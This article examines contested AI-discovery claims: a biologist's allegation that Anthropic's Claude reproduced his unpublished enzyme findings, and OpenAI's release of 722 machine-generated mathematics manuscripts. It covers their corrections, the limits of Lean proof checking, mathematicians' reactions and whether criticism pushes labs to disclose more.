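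Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The Irish Times (*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026) that he and his colleagues had studied these enzymes for four years. He said they had already made what Anthropic called Claude's key contribution more than a year earlier. They had also used Claude regularly for three years and shared their main findings with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material.

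Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. That last point is consistent with Mestre's account, since his team hadn't published. He stood to lose most of the credit even if his team had discovered the system first.

It is much harder to find out whether Claude relied on Mestre's work. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that it did. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that Mestre's team had analysed data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says Claude found for itself. Both groups could therefore have reached the same result independently. An outside auditor could search Claude's training data for passages from Mestre's drafts.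 Without such a search, readers have to rely on Anthropic's account.

Specialists were more cautious about the science than investors were. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN the results were interesting but preliminary. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called them "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's news release. Both opinions are compatible with the data, but only Zhang's helps promote the results.

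### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In September 2026 OpenAI said that an unreleased model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in mathematics, but didn't say which ones. Mathematicians complained that they couldn't check the claim without proofs. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so readers can see that it didn't produce a publishable result for most of them. OpenAI also released Lean versions of many proofs, estimates of the computing power used, and short summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families. It withheld the prompts and the model's name, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers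 Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. The true error rate is probably higher, since nobody could have read most of the manuscripts so quickly.

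A thorough check would take 1,488 person-weeks, or about 30 years of one person's working life, if two referees each spent two weeks on every family. The model used about three hours of computing per result on average, at the level of OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service.

### What a formal proof check settles

The software Lean can check the logic of a proof once someone has written formal versions of the theorem and its proof. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, explains in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that a human reader then only has to understand the terms in the theorem's statement. The reader should also check that the proof doesn't assume anything unproved, and Lean can list its assumptions.

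But the formal statement may not be the one that mathematicians care about. For example, the twin prime conjecture, which is unsolved, is that for every number N there is a prime p greater than N such that p + 2 is also prime. If someone accidentally leaves out "greater than N" when writing it in Lean, the primes 3 and 5 prove it for every N. Lean will accept that proof because it is a correct proof of a trivial statement.

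Small differences in wording can also make a problem easier. On a Lean community forum, one member argued that AI systems answering the 2025 Olympiad in Lean should all start from the same formal version of each problem, because otherwise nobody could compare their results fairly.

| Question | Does a successful Lean check answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the proof follow from the formal statement and its assumptions? | Yes |
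| Does the formal statement match the problem people meant? | No, an expert has to read it |
| Had someone already proved it? | No, someone has to search the literature |
| Does it matter, and can others learn from it? | No |
| Who deserves the credit? | No |

The table also shows why a formal check would not have prevented the Erdős mistake. Such a check tests whether a proof is correct, so the solutions GPT-5 found could all have passed even though they weren't new. OpenAI had formalised about 300 results in October, and readers still have to follow the arguments for the rest in ordinary mathematical language.

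OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, had already led to a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had been working on the problem. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), they alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, and OpenAI denies it. As with Mestre's enzymes, the company holds the evidence that could settle the dispute.

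### How mathematicians reacted

Some researchers were amazed by the collection, which includes a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who proved it would instantly get a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, compared the field to someone who spent a lifetime learning to survive in a rainforest and then found a luxury resort next door.

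Others thought OpenAI's release of complete or partial solutions to 372 math problems did harm. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that a group called the Association for Human Mathematics called it a show of power rather than scholarship and urged researchers to stop working with OpenAI. Tao shared the group's statement. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen Fields medallists had already signed an open letter warning that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics.

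Their objection would hold even if every proof were correct. Mathematicians value a proof partly for the ideas it gives them for other problems, and many couldn't get any from these manuscripts. A mathematician who tried to read one told a colleague that as a journal editor he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". A correct but unreadable proof can still be useful, since others know the theorem is true and can look for a clearer argument. But a young researcher may struggle to get a job by explaining a theorem that OpenAI has already proved.

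Outsiders have since accepted some of the results, including those that Epoch AI counted as solutions in its Erdős test. The conjectures in that test suit formal checking unusually well because Epoch had agreed on their Lean statements in advance. We can't judge from them how reliable the unformalised manuscripts are, and researchers expected that checking everything could take years.

### Does criticism make labs disclose more?

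Labs sometimes released more after people complained. OpenAI followed its vague September claim with proofs, the number of problems attempted, and a public record of corrections. It also consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians it had helped assemble. Google DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3 after scientists protested. The OpenAI case is weaker evidence that criticism leads labs to release more, because OpenAI may have meant to publish its proofs anyway, while DeepMind promised its code only under pressure.

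Criticism has done less to make OpenAI reveal how it gets its results. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that the advisory group had recommended publishing the prompts and the model's name, and that OpenAI published neither. OpenAI loses little by publishing a proof, which advertises the model that produced it, but details of the model could help a competitor.

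Labs may also worry more about coming second to a competitor than about criticism such as an open letter. OpenAI says it set its model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. It spent millions of dollars on computing.

The clearest sign that people are saying less comes from outside the labs. Mestre is winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other companies' models. Buckmaster says some young mathematicians fear that their use of OpenAI's tools contributed to its results, and they may now talk less about their research. If that spreads, AI companies will have made other scientists more secretive without becoming much more open.

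These cases can't show whether criticism makes labs announce less overall. They attracted attention because they caused public disputes, and three of the five announcements came from OpenAI or its staff. If a lab drops a claim because it fears embarrassment, outsiders can't tell whether the result was good or bad without the lab's records of what it considered announcing.
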